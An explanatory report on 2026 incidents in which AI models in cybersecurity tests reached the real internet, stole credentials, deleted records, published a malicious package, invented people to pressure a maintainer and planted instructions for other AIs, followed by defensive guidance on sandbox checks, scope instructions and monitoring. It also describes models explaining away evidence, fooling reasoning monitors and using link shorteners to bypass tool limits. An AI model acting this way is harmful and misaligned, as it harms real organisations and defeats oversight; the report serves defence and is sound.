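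The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had identified six runs in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. The earliest dated from April, so about three months had passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything either.

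All three incidents happened in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of data. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it set no limits on where to look. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the network, and Claude did have internet access. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect released products, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities.

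| Model | Why it looked elsewhere | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | It had trouble reaching its fictional target, which shared a name with a real company's website | Took credentials, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | It planned to plant a software package that its fictional target would install | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
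| An internal research model, one run | The environment shut down its target partway through | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not have to break through any isolation. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

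Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the search had missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January, and nobody noticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case as serious. A record of outbound connections, kept outside the sandbox, would probably have revealed the problem sooner and with much less work.

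### Whether the sandbox or the model was at fault

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. On this view, the models attacked real systems mainly because their prompt was wrong and the network was open.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, withdrew that judgement. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. After closer study, it found that biased reasoning led the models to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and that they were recklessly willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

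The evidence for bias in Mythos 5 is strong. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only about 1% of cases. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with added signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to write that they might be real, but it took actions outside its sandbox about as often as before. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

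In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that the research model stopped once it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original outcome may have been lucky.

Both explanations are partly right. The open connection explains how Claude could reach real companies, and the faults in its behaviour help explain why it attacked them. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The September findings are more worrying for anyone who runs a sandbox, because they show that a model may get out by accident and not notice, or notice and carry on.

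### Access that was open on purpose

AISI published its own case on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

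AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The incidents happened through the internet access AISI had allowed. In the most serious one, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

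AISI also discovered its case much sooner, after three days rather than three months. Its agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and on the 28th its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But general security monitoring had happened to flag an unusual route, and an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone undetected for longer.

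Internet access also let supposedly separate runs affect one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is for a single hard challenge with the internet always open, while Anthropic's 6 in 141,006 covers a large number of runs in which access was only possible. The nearly 2,000-fold difference between these rates therefore doesn't measure how dangerous AISI's tests were relative to Anthropic's.

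AISI says it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a reason for granting internet access and is building finer network controls. In a later post, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The company with the assistant should likewise review each network exception when it changes models, even if the exception has caused no trouble so far.

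### Checks before a run

Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These practices do not apply to customers who use Anthropic's ordinary models, but the company's unfiltered test copy of the assistant carries some of the same risks.

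| Practice | Failure it addresses | Version for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed | Nobody had found the open connection | A script tries to get out, and the run starts only if it fails |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | Models that could not reach their targets looked for others | A tester completes the task once in the same set-up |
| State the scope as an instruction | The prompt wrongly said there was no internet access and set no limits | "Use only the files in this folder. Do not contact any website." |
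| Monitor in real time | Anthropic learned of the attacks after months and AISI after days | A separate program compares each action with the scope |
| Stop the run and alert a person | Mythos 5 took about 1,850 more actions after reaching the internet | The agent loop ends, and the engineer on duty gets a message |

Checking only the machine where the agent starts is not enough. In the Opus 4.7 runs, that machine had direct internet access. But the research model got out through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own connections, and Mythos 5 used credentials that it found during the exercise. A script that tried to load a website from the starting machine would probably have caught only the Opus 4.7 case. A more thorough check for the company might look like this:

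```
before each test run, from every machine the agent can reach,
using every key it could find there:
    try to look up an outside name and open an outside address
    try to reach internal systems and other jobs
    ask each permitted service for something it should refuse
    try to read a file outside the job's folder
    if any attempt succeeds, do not start the run

from outside the sandbox:
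    confirm that the log recorded every attempt

once a week, in an empty sandbox:
    open a connection on purpose and confirm that the check finds it
```

The weekly step guards against a check that always passes because it is broken. For customers' jobs, the company could run the full check whenever it changes the sandbox and a shorter one each time a microVM starts.

A correctly configured sandbox can still have a flaw in its software. During outside testing, a partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit such a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Anthropic therefore recommends that testers have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. They should tell it to stop and report if it succeeds, supervise it closely, cut off its internet access and ideally run the whole exercise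 inside a second sandbox. Finding nothing offers only limited reassurance, because the model may have lacked time or held back.

Configuration mistakes are probably more common than models breaking out of a sandbox. When Anthropic searched recent internal tests that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system. A company with little time should therefore run the simple connection checks before it pays for an attempt to break the virtual machine.

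### Tasks that can be finished and limits that hold

A task can be solvable at the start and become impossible later. The research model's target was set to run for only 24 hours, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. When the target disappeared, the model searched for it. The check should confirm that everything the task needs will stay available until the run ends.

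AISI's experience suggests that this reduces the risk without removing it. A mistake in some of its prompts led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But in other runs, agents had the instructions they needed and still exceeded the scope.

Giving the model an acceptable way to stop may also help. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending a broken task, which the model could use without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replay started at the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it used the command within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time. The company's assistant should likewise be able to tell a user that it can't finish a job, and a retry system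 shouldn't automatically send it back to look for another way.

Anthropic also recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, a model that finds a working connection may trust the prompt and decide that the connection is part of a simulation. The first sentence remains a clear instruction even if someone has left the network open. In replays of the Opus 4.7 runs, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack also made the model much less likely to continue.

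But an instruction can quickly lose its effect. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points close to its harmful actions and added a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task.

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model was already pursuing a harmful plan in these replays, so they do not show how well the same words would have worked at the start. They do suggest that repeating the scope during long jobs helps. Even with no turns in between, the reminder failed one time in ten, so the network rules should not depend on it.

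### Watching and stopping a run

Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In the Mythos 5 run, the model reached the internet at about its 30th action but did not publish a package until about its 1,400th. Ending the run at the first outside connection would have prevented everything that followed, including the package's publication.

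Anthropic recommends that evaluators monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and give the monitor the scope of the exercise. Reasoning can reveal a harmful plan before the model carries it out, but it can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors, which review reasoning after a run, on the transcripts of its incidents. The monitors caught every incident except the Mythos 5 case, in which the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was at risk.

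In AISI's simulated reconstruction of its incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from several developers, and they warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. The company should therefore pair any monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning with a simple rule that does not depend on that reasoning, such as ending a test run if anything in it contacts an address that is not on the list. Invalid justifications cannot affect such a rule, but it will miss the misuse of an address that is on the list.

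Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, and that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic tested the defences on cases it already knew about. As with a fix for a jailbreak, a better test would use cases that the monitors' designers have not seen.

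Monitors also raise false alarms. If one wrongly stopped 0.1% of runs, it would interrupt about 141 of the 141,006 that Anthropic first searched, compared with the six in which Anthropic found real attacks. This would be a minor inconvenience in testing, where someone can restart the run, but it could be a bigger problem for a customer whose two-hour job ends for no reason. For ordinary jobs, the company could stop the job immediately when code tries to cross the sandbox's boundary and ask the user about less clear cases.

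The alert is useful only if somebody responds. The company can rehearse by staging a harmless violation at night, such as a request to a dummy address, and timing how long the job takes to stop and how long an engineer takes to read the message. It should also practise stopping every test at once, as AISI had to do.

### What a weakened sandbox measures

Anthropic also tests how models behave when a sandbox fails. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the models that Anthropic released in November. Testers deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

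| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

These rates measure how likely a model is to use an opening in a sandbox, not how well the sandbox contains it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes the change as a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests. A buyer therefore cannot use the 3.1% to judge a sandbox product, nor can the company assume its own sandbox will fail 3.1% of the time.

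The fall from 39% is large, but the difference between the two newer models, two scenarios in 1,000, is too small to matter. The rates may be low partly because the models can recognise a test.

The result also depends heavily on the situation. In Anthropic's simulation of the capture-the-flag incidents, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

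A model can become less inclined to leave a sandbox while becoming more able to. Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The skills needed to find known flaws partly overlap with those needed to break out of a virtual machine. The company should therefore treat a low rate in a weakened sandbox as a reason to prefer one model over another, but still keep its isolation software up to date.

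### Harms that no sandbox stops

A sandbox cannot detect whether the assistant is using permitted access for a good purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder examples than the summer's attacks. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

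A network filter may not be able to distinguish a form the user wanted to send from one the user did not. The company could block all form submissions, but then the assistant could not book a meeting room. A better compromise is to let the assistant fill in the form and have the user submit it, though this works only if the user can see what the form will do.

In other cases, Claude used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The company's own tool accepts only addresses that the user typed or a search returned, but a short link could bypass such a rule by redirecting to another site. The tool should apply its rules again after every redirect.

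Harm can also leave the sandbox in the work the assistant returns. For example, a planted instruction could make the assistant add a harmful macro, a small program inside a document, to the user's spreadsheet. The macro does nothing in the microVM, but the company's system copies the spreadsheet back to the user's folder, as it should. When the user opens the file on an ordinary computer, the macro runs, and the sandbox no longer limits what it can access.

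Both of the summer's most serious attacks relied on people or software trusting an agent's output. Mythos 5's package caused damage when other people's systems installed it, including a security firm's scanner that apparently treated new packages as safe to install. AISI's agent needed a maintainer to approve its code, and also planted instructions for other AI systems to follow. A human reviewer stopped the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

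The company can reduce this risk by removing macros the user did not ask for and listing any file that can run as a program. It can also open finished files in a fresh sandbox and watch what they do, although a harmful file may stay inactive until it reaches a user's computer. Any program that acts on the assistant's output automatically, such as a payment system that reads the finished spreadsheet, needs its own limits on what it will accept.
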